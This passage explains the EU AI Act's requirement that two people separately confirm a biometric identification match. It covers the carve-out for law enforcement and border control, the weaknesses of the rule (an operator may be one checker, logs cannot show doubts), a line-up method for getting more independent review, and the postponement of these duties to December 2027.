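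A large exception allows EU or national law to remove the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the rule may end up weakest where it would be most valuable. The exception is presumably meant to avoid delay, for example when police are looking for a suspect who is about to leave a station.

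Requiring two people to check a match "separately" is stricter than most approval rules, but it doesn't guarantee independent judgments. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatic logs of the separate checks could be enough. Both people may look at the same blurred image after the software has proposed a match, and a log of two confirmations wouldn't show whether either had doubts. An organisation could get a more independent second judgment by mixing the proposed match with several similar faces and asking the second person to pick one.

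The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for this category now apply from 2 December 2027.
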